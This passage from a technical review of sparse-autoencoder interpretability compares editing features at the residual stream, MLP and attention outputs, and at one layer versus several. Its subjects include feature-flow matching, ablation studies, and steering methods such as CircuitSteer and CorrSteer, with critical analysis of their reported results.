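Two latents can have similar decoder directions without being active together. To check for this, Laptev and colleagues took 250 samples from each of four collections (web text, short stories, mathematical text and Python code) and picked five random tokens from each sample. For every active residual latent at every layer, they recorded which of its three predecessors were also active. This gives seven groups for the possible combinations of active predecessors, plus an eighth, which they call "From nowhere", for latents with none.

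The similarity scores generally differed between groups as expected. For example, latents with only an MLP predecessor differed in $s^{(A)}$ from those with both an MLP and an attention predecessor in every significance test. So decoder similarity is informative about which latents are active together. But the largest group was "From nowhere", which Laptev and colleagues attribute to sporadic activations or matching errors.

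In layers 0 to 5, many latents had no active predecessor or only a residual one. The shares were fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. From layer 16 onwards, the share with only a residual predecessor grew, while the share with only an MLP predecessor rose briefly around layer 18 and then fell. The last layers seem to create few new features and mostly carry existing ones forward. In the example above, the carried 6 tends to become a larger part of the total, so ablating an MLP latent near the output would usually leave most of the feature in place.

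Attention predecessors were rare in Gemma, but the dictionaries may be the cause rather than the model. When Laptev and colleagues repeated the analysis with Llama Scope, a public suite of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, attention predecessors were much more common, and they suspect that their own attention dictionaries were poorly trained. The trend with depth was roughly the same in both models.

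A latent's source also varied with the text. A latent that had only an attention predecessor at one token had a 45% chance of having both a residual and an attention predecessor at another. This is a problem for the view that an edit belongs at the source, because a researcher who picks one block for all tokens will sometimes edit a block that contributed nothing to the latent.

### Removing one predecessor or all of them

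Laptev and colleagues then tested whether the predecessors cause the later latent to be active. They took 35 web texts, five random tokens from each, and up to 25 active residual latents per token at layers 6, 12 and 18, which gave 13,106 latents in total. Where a latent had at least one active predecessor, they multiplied the predecessors' values by a factor $r$ at that token only, with $r = 0$ ablating them, and kept the error term. They then reran the model, re-encoded the residual stream after the layer, and recorded the share of target latents that switched off and the relative drop in activation, $1 - v_{\text{new}}/v_{\text{old}}$.

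The experiments compared four ways of choosing the predecessors: the single best match, the five best matches together, one of those five at random, and a method from earlier work that pairs the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one. Choosing at random from the top five sharply reduced the success rate, so the best match carries causal information. For MLP and attention predecessors, ablating all five matches did about as well as ablating the best one. These two methods differed mainly when a residual predecessor was active together with an MLP or attention predecessor.

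In most cases, the target switched off only when they removed every active predecessor. The example suggests why. Suppose the target latent reads the coefficient of 10 and stays active above a threshold of 2. Removing the MLP's contribution leaves 7. Removing the carried part leaves 4, if the blocks still write what they wrote before. The latent stays active in both cases, but removing both parts leaves 1 and switches it off. A latent whose whole value comes from the MLP would need only one ablation.

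This account also fits the findings that removing a predecessor lowered the target's activation more when no other predecessor was active, and that residual predecessors had the most influence overall. Laptev and colleagues also found that the drop in activation grew nonlinearly as they reduced $r$, which they take as a sign that information still arrives by other routes. The threshold could explain part of the nonlinearity, since scaling all three contributions to a quarter leaves a total of 2.5 and keeps the latent active, but scaling them to a tenth leaves 1 and switches it off.

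When a target feature had active predecessors in both the residual stream and a block's output, ablating the residual predecessor switched off the target in about half of cases. In the other half, it switched off the block's predecessor and the target stayed active. In both cases, the ablation did more than subtract the part of the target carried by the residual stream, because it also changed the outputs of the layer's blocks.

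Some targets remain active when none of their predecessors are active, so the matches are incomplete. A target's encoder responds to anything in the residual stream that overlaps with its encoder vector, including the error term and latents that were not the best match. Ablating the matched latents leaves these other contributions in place.

Sometimes a target gained a new predecessor after an edit. This is unsurprising if the edit removed the carried part, because a block that reads the changed stream may write the direction more strongly and activate its own matching latent. But Laptev and colleagues also saw new attention predecessors after ablating an MLP latent in the same layer. Attention runs before the MLP in that layer, so the edit could not have changed the attention output at that token. They attributed these infrequent cases to sporadic behaviour in the model's internal computations.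 A simpler explanation would be small numerical differences between the two runs, affecting latents close to their thresholds.

These experiments measure what keeps a later latent active, but changing a latent does not necessarily change the model's text. Laptev and colleagues then edited matched latents at several layers to steer the model's topics.

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) compares decoder matching with a more direct measure of what an MLP contributes. It encodes the stream after a layer twice with the same residual dictionary, once as it is and once without the MLP output:

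$$\Delta z = E(r_\ell) - E(r_\ell - m_\ell).$$

With a threshold of 2, the target in the example goes from 10 to 7, so $\Delta z$ is 3. If the threshold were 8, the target would switch off and $\Delta z$ would be 10, even though the MLP wrote the same 3 units. Cosine similarity cannot distinguish these cases, because it depends on neither the amount the MLP writes nor the target's threshold. But the direct measure removes the whole MLP output, so it cannot show which MLP latent was responsible.

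### What circuit studies learned from attention and MLP latents

Researchers were editing latents at these sites before large public suites of dictionaries existed. In 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained dictionaries on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They measured a latent's importance by its indirect effect on some measure $m$ of the output:

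$$\text{IE} = m\big(x \mid \text{latent set to its value on } x'\big) - m(x).$$

For example, $x$ might be "The teacher", $x'$ "The teachers", and $m$ the difference in log-probability between "are" and "is". Running the model separately for every latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. The estimate that needed the least computation was accurate for most latents but too low in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream, so a comparison of sites that relied on it would understate the importance of latents there. They instead averaged gradients at ten points between the two values, which was more accurate in those places.

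In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Latents therefore looked much more compact than neurons, although *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits of neurons are sparse as well. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error terms from their circuits, performance collapsed. Removing the error terms of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage, which is consistent with later results from replacing Gemma 2's activations with reconstructions.

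Tracing the circuit also produced an account of how the model handles a sentence such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with a distant subject. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the clause that separates it from the verb. The number information moves to the end of that clause, and later latents then promote the right verb form. A residual ablation alone could show that number information matters at a given layer, but not which block wrote it.

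Marks and colleagues also used ablation to remove a bias from a classifier. They trained the classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They found 67 latents in its circuit and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later Alignment Forum post, divides those 55 into 10 from a dictionary on the token embeddings, which form the residual stream before the first layer, and 45 from later points in the model.

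| Latents ablated | Accuracy on balanced data | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The 45 later latents | 84% | 58.5% |

The ten embedding latents account for most of the gain. This supports editing a feature where it enters the model, but in this task the feature enters with words such as "she", before any attention or MLP block has run. The post argues that the task is too easy to validate the method. A classifier trained on layer 1, with gendered words deleted from the training texts, reached 93.7% accuracy without any latents.

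A better case for editing a block's output comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The right continuation is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that some attention heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not identified the signal. Kissane and colleagues ablated the latents of layer 5's attention output one at a time, keeping the error term. Ablating any one of three latents noticeably reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", and all three were active on repeated names that had earlier appeared just before or after the word "and".

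They then tested this interpretation without a dictionary, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. Outputs from prompts with different names and added filler text preserved 93% of the model's preference, relative to zeroing those outputs. Outputs from prompts that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. The latents had helped identify the right property, and the ablations had located it in a particular attention block. Ablating residual latents after layer 5 would also have removed anything that earlier layers had written along the same directions.

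Because these dictionaries read the heads' outputs before the output matrix, a latent's decoder direction splits into one piece per head. Kissane and colleagues use the length of each piece to estimate how much of latent $i$ comes from head $k$:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

A residual-stream latent cannot be broken down this way, because its direction does not show which heads wrote it. Kissane and colleagues also found many latents that predict the next word of a repeated sequence. They knew of none in MLP dictionaries and suggested that such latents exist only in attention outputs.

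A feature's source may also lie at a different token. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in the first Gemma 2B model, using dictionaries on the residual stream and attention outputs, and transcoders for the MLPs. The prompts gave examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small", and the model had to continue the pattern. One set of latents made the model carry out the task, and nearly 90% of their total activation fell on the arrows. Another set, active earlier in the prompt, detected completed examples of the task. Disabling this second set also disabled the first.

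Attention and MLP blocks link the two sets of latents, so an attention latent at the arrow may only mark where information from earlier tokens arrives. Laptev and colleagues looked for predecessors at the same token, so they would have identified only that last step. Editing the attention block's output there would prevent the information from arriving but leave the detecting latents active.

The choice of dictionary at the MLP also matters. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the MLP's output with a transcoder's output raised Gemma 2 2B's loss more than replacing it with an MLP-output SAE's reconstruction. This is a disadvantage mainly for edits that replace the activation with the dictionary's output.

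### Comparisons between the sites

No published experiment appears to have compared all three sites using the same concepts, tokens and edit strengths. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) produced the closest results on dictionary latents as a by-product of *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, a study of whether dictionaries still work after half of a model's weights are pruned. They tested Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 of a pruned Gemma 2 2B, but reported intervention scores only for the residual stream and the MLP output.

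One of their tests, RAVEL, changes the latents associated with one attribute of a city or a Nobel laureate. It produces two scores, and higher is better for both. The cause score measures whether the model's answer about that attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score measures whether the answer stays the same when the latents of another attribute change.

| Attribute | Cause, residual | Cause, MLP | Isolation, residual | Isolation, MLP |
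|---|---|---|---|---|
| City: country | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| City: continent | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| City: language | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Laureate: birth country | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Laureate: field | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Laureate: gender | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Each site has the higher cause score for three of the six attributes, but isolation is better at the residual stream for all six. This counts against the idea that editing a block's output has fewer side effects because it changes less. However, the comparison is not fair, because the residual dictionary explained 87% of the variance at its site and the MLP dictionary only 63%. The two evaluations were also probably run under different conditions. Gupte and colleagues list the unedited model's loss as 5.06 in the MLP evaluation and 3.13 in the residual one, but that loss should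 not depend on the dictionary. With lightly pruned versions of both dictionaries, for which the listed losses agree, isolation was again better at the residual stream for all six attributes.

Two further tests also favoured the residual stream. In the first, ablating the 50 latents most closely tied to a misleading cue, such as gender, improved a classifier by 0.37 with residual latents and 0.10 with MLP latents. In the second, ablating the 50 latents most relevant to one class damaged that class's classifier more than the other classes' classifiers, by 0.11 with residual latents and 0.09 with MLP latents. As in the example at the start of this section, we would expect such a gap even if both dictionaries were equally good, because a residual ablation removes the whole accumulated coefficient and an MLP ablation removes only one block's share. The tests are also in doubt because *Where You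 Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) cites work in which both failed three separate reliability checks.

Any comparison of sites would have to avoid a problem found in Noël's own experiments. Researchers usually ablate a latent at the token where it is most active, so where they measure its effect depends on the dictionary. Noël trained six residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B from the same starting weights, so that a given latent meant the same thing in each. Between any two of them, a latent's most active token was the same only 13.9% of the time. Latent-specific differences between dictionaries made up 7.6% of the variance in measured effects when each dictionary's own tokens were used, but a share indistinguishable from zero when the same tokens were used for all six.

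Dictionaries at different sites could differ even more. An MLP latent is most active where the MLP writes the most of a feature, while a residual latent is most active where the accumulated amount is greatest, perhaps several words later. A latent in one dictionary may also have no match in another. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that dictionaries trained on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of the same layer capture different features.

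*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers at a different part of the attention block, using latents of the query vectors, which help determine which earlier tokens a head attends to. Middle layers worked best in both models tested, but the paper compares layers at only this one site, so the result doesn't show whether the edit belongs in the output that writes the feature.

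Steering vectors trained without a dictionary provide a more closely matched comparison. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compares two vectors trained to improve the reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first is added to the residual stream after the penultimate layer, just before the last layer's attention block. The second is added after that attention block, which has the same effect on the stream as adding it to the attention output. The second vector matched the first, with a mean accuracy of 38.8%, and the two positions also gave indistinguishable results in another model. The first vector worked mainly through the MLP and directly on the output, largely bypassing attention. Because training adjusted each vector to its own position, the comparison avoids the problem of unequal edit strengths. But only the last MLP block comes after both edits, so the result may not hold for earlier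 layers.

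## The view that the edit should be made at several layers

When Laptev and colleagues removed one predecessor of a residual-stream latent, the latent usually stayed active because its other predecessors still supplied enough of the direction. An edit meant to change the model's text may fail for the same reason. If the model represents a topic with latents at layers 7, 12 and 20, editing one leaves the others in place.

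Some researchers therefore edit several layers in the same forward pass. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) add that later layers can move the residual stream back towards its unedited state, and that further edits at those layers prevent this. Laptev and colleagues suggest that suppressing a topic at one layer may take such a large change that the activation no longer resembles what later layers normally receive, and that several smaller changes might avoid this.

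Suppose an edit to Gemma 2 2B has to add 12 units along some direction by the end of the model, and that no block changes what is added. A single edit after layer 6 gives all 12 units to every layer from 7 onward. If 3 units are added after each of layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 instead, layers 7 to 12 receive 3 units, layers 13 to 18 receive 6, layers 19 to 24 receive 9, and the last layer receives all 12. Spreading out the edit disturbs the early layers less, but the middle layers also receive a smaller change.

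Saadatinia and colleagues treat compensation by later layers as an obstacle, while Laptev and colleagues suggest that it helps, because later layers can restore ordinary language after an early edit removes a topic. Both could be right if later layers restore fluency but not the topic. Neither paper measures how those layers respond.

### Suppressing and promoting topics in Gemma 2 2B

Laptev and colleagues tested the idea with flow graphs, built by matching latents from one layer to the next. To suppress scientific topics, they picked ten residual-stream latents by their descriptions on Neuronpedia, including one for gravity at layer 3 and one for particle physics at layer 24. They traced these through the model and kept the related latents they found. The model then continued the sentence "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is" for up to 96 tokens.

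GPT-4o mini rated each continuation from 0 to 5 for coherence and for how much it concerned the topic, which they call the behavioral score. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the suppression score is

$$(1 - \text{Behavioral}) \times \text{Coherence}.$$

A text rated 0.2 for the topic and 0.8 for coherence scores 0.64. Gibberish scores 0, but a coherent text about cooking scores 1, even though it is a poor completion of a sentence about physics.

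A per-layer edit rescaled the chosen latents at one layer, while a cumulative edit rescaled those at that layer and all earlier ones. The best cumulative edits suppressed the topic better than the best per-layer edits, and both did better than editing only the ten starting latents. The results of cumulative edits also depended less on the strength of the edit. With stronger per-layer edits, the best layer moved towards the start of the model.

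This is weak evidence for spreading an edit over several layers. A cumulative edit changes more latents than a per-layer edit, and the comparison did not control for the total change. The ten starting latents lie at seven layers, so it is unclear how much their poorer result counts against single-layer editing. The comparison also used only one topic and one prompt.

To promote a topic, Laptev and colleagues started from one layer 12 latent for each of four themes: anger, mental health, weddings and religion. They added the decoder directions of related latents at every token while the model continued "I think" for up to 36 tokens. They expected later edits to need less strength, so besides a constant coefficient they tried one that changed linearly with depth and one that shrank exponentially. Cumulative edits usually made the topic more prominent than per-layer edits did, but they could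 also make the text less coherent.

Suppression and promotion differ partly because an ablation can remove only the value a latent still has, while each addition contributes its full amount whatever the earlier edits have done. For example, once an edit has removed a topic at layer 5, the matching latent at layer 6 has little value left, so ablating it changes little unless layer 6 has written the topic again.

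In a smaller experiment on promoting the theme of research methods, the starting latents were between layers 12 and 25, but the best result came from layer 5. The cumulative version multiplied the coefficient by $e^{-0.25\,\ell}$ at layer $\ell$. With one latent at each of the 26 layers, the first six layers would receive 78% of the total strength, before any adjustment for how strongly each latent is normally active. This makes the cumulative version closer to an early edit than to one spread over the model. Laptev and colleagues say they did not tune these settings properly.

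### How CircuitSteer builds its edit

CircuitSteer uses residual-stream dictionaries at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of Gemma 2 2B, and at layers 3, 8, 16, 24 and 29 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It needs one set of prompts that show the unwanted behaviour and another set that do not.

1. On each prompt, it links a latent $i$ at one dictionary layer to a latent $j$ at the next if both have values above 1.5 and the cosine similarity of their decoder directions exceeds 0.10.
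2. It scores each link by how much more often it occurs on the target prompts: $S = P(\text{link} \mid \text{target}) - P(\text{link} \mid \text{contrast})$. A link found on 40% of target prompts and 10% of contrast prompts scores 0.30. It discards links that score 0.05 or less and keeps the 30 best.
3. At each layer, it averages the decoder directions of the set $F_\ell$ of latents that belong to a retained link: $v_\ell = \frac{1}{|F_\ell|}\sum_{i \in F_\ell} d_i$.
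4. While the model generates text, it adds $\lambda v_\ell$ to the residual stream at all of these layers. The coefficient $\lambda$ is the same everywhere, and a negative value suppresses the behaviour.

The cosine condition is meant to prevent edits from cancelling, as they would if a direction were added at layer 6 and its opposite at layer 12. CircuitSteer's threshold of 0.10 excludes most unrelated pairs, since random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in size. But it admits directions that are 84 degrees apart, so it does not ensure that the edits at different layers point the same way. Laptev and colleagues required a higher similarity, 0.5, between successive residual latents when they built graphs for promoting a topic.

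Saadatinia and colleagues average the directions so that $\lambda$ has a consistent effect however many latents a layer contributes. This works only if the directions are nearly parallel. The average of $k$ perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the edit to a layer with nine such latents would be a third as long as the edit to a layer with one.

### Main results

Saadatinia and colleagues tried to reduce toxicity (on the RealToxicityPrompts and Jigsaw datasets), anger, and sycophancy, defined as choosing the answer that matches the user's stated opinion. They measured the fall in the probability that a classifier assigned to toxicity or anger, and for sycophancy, the fall in the probability of the sycophantic answer. They also divided the perplexity of the steered text by that of the unsteered text. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between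 at each step, and a ratio of 1 means that steering did not change it.

A result counted as valid if the perplexity ratio was between 0.01 and 1.5 and the reduction was at least 0.02. The table gives the largest valid reduction over the settings tried, with the perplexity ratio in brackets. The eight baselines included prompting, fine-tuning within a small subspace and two methods that steer with SAE latents at a single layer. Three of the baselines are named below. ITI shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, RepE adds directions fitted to the activations, and SAE-SSV is one of the single-layer SAE methods.

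| Model and task | CircuitSteer | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.113 (1.32) | ITI, 0.119 (1.12) |
| Gemma, Jigsaw | 0.072 (0.93) | ITI, 0.027 (1.04) |
| Gemma, anger | 0.135 (0.86) | ITI, 0.230 (1.23) |
| Gemma, sycophancy | 0.057 (1.04) | none valid |
| Llama, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.128 (0.51) | SAE-SSV, 0.125 (0.34) |
| Llama, Jigsaw | 0.034 (0.60) | ITI, 0.077 (0.41) |
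| Llama, anger | 0.091 (0.79) | RepE, 0.147 (0.37) |
| Llama, sycophancy | 0.156 (1.37) | ITI, 0.356 (1.03) |

CircuitSteer's advantage is that it works across more tasks than the other methods. It was the only method with a valid result in all eight cases, though it had the largest reduction in only three. Its reduction was statistically distinguishable from zero in every case except Jigsaw on Llama.

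Another baseline, contrastive activation addition (CAA), was tested at one layer and at several. It uses no dictionary and instead adds the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. The multi-layer version had the larger reduction in four of the five cases where both versions had valid results. On the larger Qwen3.5-27B, multi-layer CAA with a coefficient of −1 reduced toxicity by 0.241, while single-layer CAA with a coefficient of −4 reduced it by 0.209. If the multi-layer version used three layers, as in the main tests on the smaller models, its coefficients summed to only −3, so greater total strength would not explain its advantage unless its vectors were longer.

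### One layer against several in CircuitSteer's ablations

Saadatinia and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, with $\lambda$ fixed at −3 for Gemma and −1.5 for Llama. They measured toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts. A dash marks a perplexity ratio outside the valid range.

| Version | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, toxicity | Gemma, sycophancy | Llama, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
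| Full method | 0.075 (1.06) | 0.090 (0.12) | 0.054 (1.04) | 0.128 (1.49) |
| No alignment condition | 0.088 (0.97) | 0.073 (0.11) | — | 0.093 (1.34) |
| Only opposed directions | 0.046 (0.96) | 0.024 (1.04) | — | 0.043 (1.25) |
| Random projection instead of SAE | 0.062 (1.01) | — | — | — |
| One middle layer | 0.057 (0.94) | 0.090 (0.12) | — | 0.193 (1.04) |

They conclude that all three ingredients (trained latents, alignment and several layers) are necessary. They also write that on Llama only the full method meaningfully reduced sycophancy while preserving fluency. Their own figures contradict this. The single-layer version reduced sycophancy by 0.193 and barely changed perplexity, while the full method reduced sycophancy by 0.128 and came close to the perplexity limit of 1.5. The two versions tied on toxicity in Llama.

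The results on Gemma support the multi-layer view more strongly. Only the full method had a valid result on sycophancy, and on toxicity it scored 0.075 against 0.057 for the single-layer version. That gap is small, since the full method scored 0.086 at the same setting in another of the paper's experiments, so repeated runs can differ by more than half the gap. A random projection scored 0.062 on toxicity, slightly above the single-layer version, and dropping the alignment condition gave the best result. On sycophancy, every reduced version failed at the one coefficient tested, but a single-layer edit might have been valid at another.

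A further experiment varied the number of layers with $\lambda$ fixed at −3. Going from one layer to four raised the toxicity reduction from 0.040 to 0.086 on Gemma and from 0.082 to 0.099 on Llama. On Llama, one layer achieved more than four fifths of the effect of four. Each added layer contributes another $\lambda v_\ell$, so the total strength also rises with the number of layers. A fairer test would compare four layers at −3 with one layer at about −12.

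### The matched-layer control

Saadatinia and colleagues applied CAA at the same four Gemma layers to test whether CircuitSteer's advantage comes from alignment or from using more layers. CAA reduced toxicity more (0.232 against 0.113), but only two of its seven coefficients kept perplexity in the valid range, compared with all seven for CircuitSteer. On sycophancy, CAA's only valid coefficient was zero, which means no edit, while CircuitSteer had four valid coefficients.

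They take this as evidence that alignment, not the number of layers, explains why CircuitSteer works on more tasks. But the control used the same coefficients for vectors that may differ greatly in length. The largest coefficient in magnitude was −4, so if decoder directions have length 1, CircuitSteer adds a vector of length at most 4 at any layer. Khan and colleagues report a typical activation length of about 188 at layer 24 of this model, so the edit there would be at most about 2% of that length. A CAA vector is a difference between average activations and can be much longer. CircuitSteer's perplexity might therefore be stable as much because its edits are weak as because they are aligned.

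The experiment on the number of layers supports the same conclusion. At one layer, CAA reduced Gemma's toxicity by 0.101 with a perplexity ratio of 1.31. At four layers, the reduction was still 0.101, but the ratio rose to 6.37. Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that extra layers help only if the directions are aligned. A simpler explanation is that CAA had already removed nearly all measurable toxicity with one layer, so the added layers could only damage the text. A test of alignment would need vectors of equal length at each layer.

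CircuitSteer had small side effects. With $\lambda$ at −3, accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 46% to 43% on Gemma and from 67.2% to 64.1% on Llama. On harmless prompts, Gemma's median perplexity rose from 27.5 to 30.4, compared with 41.8 for CAA at layer 10 alone and 46.0 at layer 15 alone. The smaller rise with CircuitSteer fits the argument for several small edits, but the test didn't include a single-layer edit that used the same latents and had the same effect on behaviour.

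### Very low perplexity

Several of the Llama results have perplexity ratios far below 1. Both the full method and the single-layer version had a ratio of 0.12 on toxicity, and CircuitSteer's ratios ranged from 0.06 to 0.10 in the experiment on the number of layers. If the unsteered text had a perplexity of 20, a ratio of 0.12 would give the steered text a perplexity of 2.4. Text that predictable often repeats itself, and a classifier would usually rate repetition of a harmless phrase as non-toxic.

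Saadatinia and colleagues say that perplexity ratios near zero indicate repetitive or collapsed text, yet they set the lower limit at 0.01. They chose the limits using a language model's fluency ratings and their own reading of texts outside the evaluation set. A low ratio could also have a harmless cause, since a few garbled unsteered texts could inflate the denominator if they averaged perplexity over texts. GPT-5.4 mini separately rated CircuitSteer above both versions of CAA on toxicity and fluency together. Still, the tie between one layer and several on Llama toxicity is hard to interpret without knowing whether the texts were readable. The sycophancy result does not have this problem, because the single-layer version had a ratio of 1.04.

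### One latent or one from every layer

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) compare single-layer and multi-layer edits on a wider range of tasks. They record which residual-stream latents are active while the model generates answers and correlate each latent's value with whether the answer is correct. They then add each selected latent's decoder direction during generation, multiplied by the latent's average value on correct answers.

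One version uses the single latent with the highest correlation anywhere in the model. Another uses the best latent from each layer except the first. A pruned version keeps only the latents that improve accuracy on validation data when used alone. The table shows scores on Gemma 2 2B, averaged over five random seeds (three for GSM8K).

| Benchmark | Unsteered | One latent | One per layer | Pruned |
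|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 52.2 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 30.4 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| BBQ (social bias), ambiguous | 59.5 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| BBQ, unambiguous | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
| XSTest (telling safe from unsafe requests) | 86.4 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
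| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.4 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

Before rounding, one latent per layer beat the single latent on six of the eight benchmarks, though the differences on SimpleQA and XSTest are within the variation between seeds. On Llama 3.1 8B it did better on five of seven, and the gap was again largest on HarmBench (17.9 against 0.4). The single latent did better on GSM8K, where the standard deviation of 24 points suggests that at least one seed failed badly.

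Cho and colleagues see the gains as evidence that task performance depends on representations spread across layers. But one version adds a single latent and the other up to 25, so the gains could also come from adding more latents. Adding 25 latents at one layer would separate the two explanations, but CorrSteer does not test this.

Editing a pruned set of layers scored higher than editing every available layer in both of these comparisons. On ambiguous BBQ questions, Gemma scored 66.0 with edits at 7 of its 25 available layers and 62.1 with edits at all 25. On MMLU-Pro, Llama scored 35.1 with edits at 5 of 31 layers and 34.7 with edits at all 31. Editing several layers can help, but a poorly chosen latent at an extra layer can undo some of the gain.

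The strengths used also fit the argument for many small edits. Templeton and colleagues often had to clamp a latent at one layer to several times its maximum. CorrSteer's multi-layer version had a large effect on refusals even though it added each latent at only its average value, while the single latent added at that strength had no effect. But small edits accumulate in the residual stream. When Cho and colleagues doubled all coefficients on Gemma, refusals on HarmBench fell to 7.5% and the model broke down.

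Editing more layers also had side effects. Cho and colleagues measured the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong. This share was higher with one latent per layer than with a single latent on five of the eight Gemma benchmarks, including GSM8K (0.74 against 0.57) and unambiguous BBQ questions (0.27 against 0.16). On MMLU it was slightly lower (0.21 against 0.25).

Cho and colleagues found that subtracting latents at many layers did far more damage than subtracting one. They chose latents that correlated with wrong answers and subtracted their directions. Accuracy on unambiguous BBQ questions stayed at about 75% with one latent but fell to 12% with one per layer. Laptev and colleagues had suppressed a topic at many layers without such a collapse. They scaled each latent's current value, so an inactive latent caused no change, whereas subtracting a fixed vector changes the activation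 even when the latent is inactive.

### Comparing layers at equal total strength

None of these comparisons on dictionary latents uses the same total edit strength for one layer as for several. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, match methods by how far each edit shifts the model's output probabilities, but every method they compare edits all layers.

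Even at equal strength, the result would depend on how well the edits at different layers work together. Vectors learned without a dictionary can be trained to do this. In *PIVOT*, Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained vectors at every other layer from 6 to 28 of Qwen3.5-9B to make the model use a chosen teaching move, such as giving a hint or asking a student to explain a step. They trained the vectors jointly, so each can fit the changes made by the others. Decoder directions from separately trained dictionaries have not been adjusted to each other in this way, and may not combine as well.

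## Whether edits at several layers add up

When a researcher edits the same direction at several layers, part of each earlier edit remains in the residual stream at the next edited layer. An addition still contributes its full amount there, while a clamp contributes only the difference between the current value and the target value.

Suppose matching latents at three layers start at 0, and 90% of an edit remains at the next edited layer. The table gives the coefficient of the shared direction just after each edit.

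| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 at each layer | 10 | 19 | 27.1 |
| Clamp to 10 at each layer | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If each edit adds 10 units, 9 of them remain at the second edited layer, where the next addition raises the total to 19. Of those, 17.1 remain at the third edited layer, and the last addition brings the total to 27.1. If each edit instead clamps the value to 10, each later clamp starts from 9 and adds only 1.

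If a share $s$ survives between edited layers, adding $c$ at each of $n$ layers leaves

$$x_n = s\,x_{n-1} + c = c\,\frac{1-s^n}{1-s}, \qquad x_0 = 0.$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $c = 10$, the total reaches about 93 after 25 layers and never exceeds 100. If later layers amplify the edit ($s > 1$), the total grows without limit as the number of layers increases.

Even if a latent normally has a value of 10 at all three layers, adding 10 at each is too much. In the unedited model, much of the value at a later layer may have come from earlier layers, so adding the full value there adds that part twice. Holding the direction at 10 would take additions of 10, 1 and 1. Laptev and colleagues shrank their coefficients with depth, which is closer to this schedule than CircuitSteer's single coefficient for all layers. The same build-up may help explain why editing extra layers mainly damaged the text in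 Saadatinia and colleagues' matched-layer control.

### When the latents do not match

The example assumes that the three latents share a decoder direction and that each encoder reads the coefficient along it exactly. Separately trained dictionaries guarantee neither. If an encoder reads only a fraction $q$ of the coefficient, clamping to $\alpha$ gives

$$x_n = s\,x_{n-1} + (\alpha - q\,s\,x_{n-1}).$$

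With $q = 1$, the coefficient is 10 at every layer, as in the table. With $q = 0.5$, the second clamp reads 4.5 instead of 9 and adds 5.5, so the coefficients are 10, 14.5 and 16.5. With $q = 0$, the clamps accumulate exactly as additions do. Clamping therefore prevents build-up only to the extent that later latents detect the earlier edits.

Edits at several layers add up to less when their decoder directions differ. Three additions of 10 along perpendicular directions leave components of 8.1, 9 and 10, which make a vector of length 15.7, compared with 27.1 if all three shared one direction. Adding 10 units along a direction and then 10 along its opposite leaves 1 unit in the opposite direction. But a shorter vector does not always have a smaller effect, because later blocks may respond separately to each perpendicular component.

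The survival rate may also change with the size of the edit, because later blocks can respond differently to a larger one. For example, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) ablated two MLP neurons (not dictionary latents) together, and components that had been neutral or opposed to the model's verdict began to support it.

### Training a dictionary on what is new at each layer

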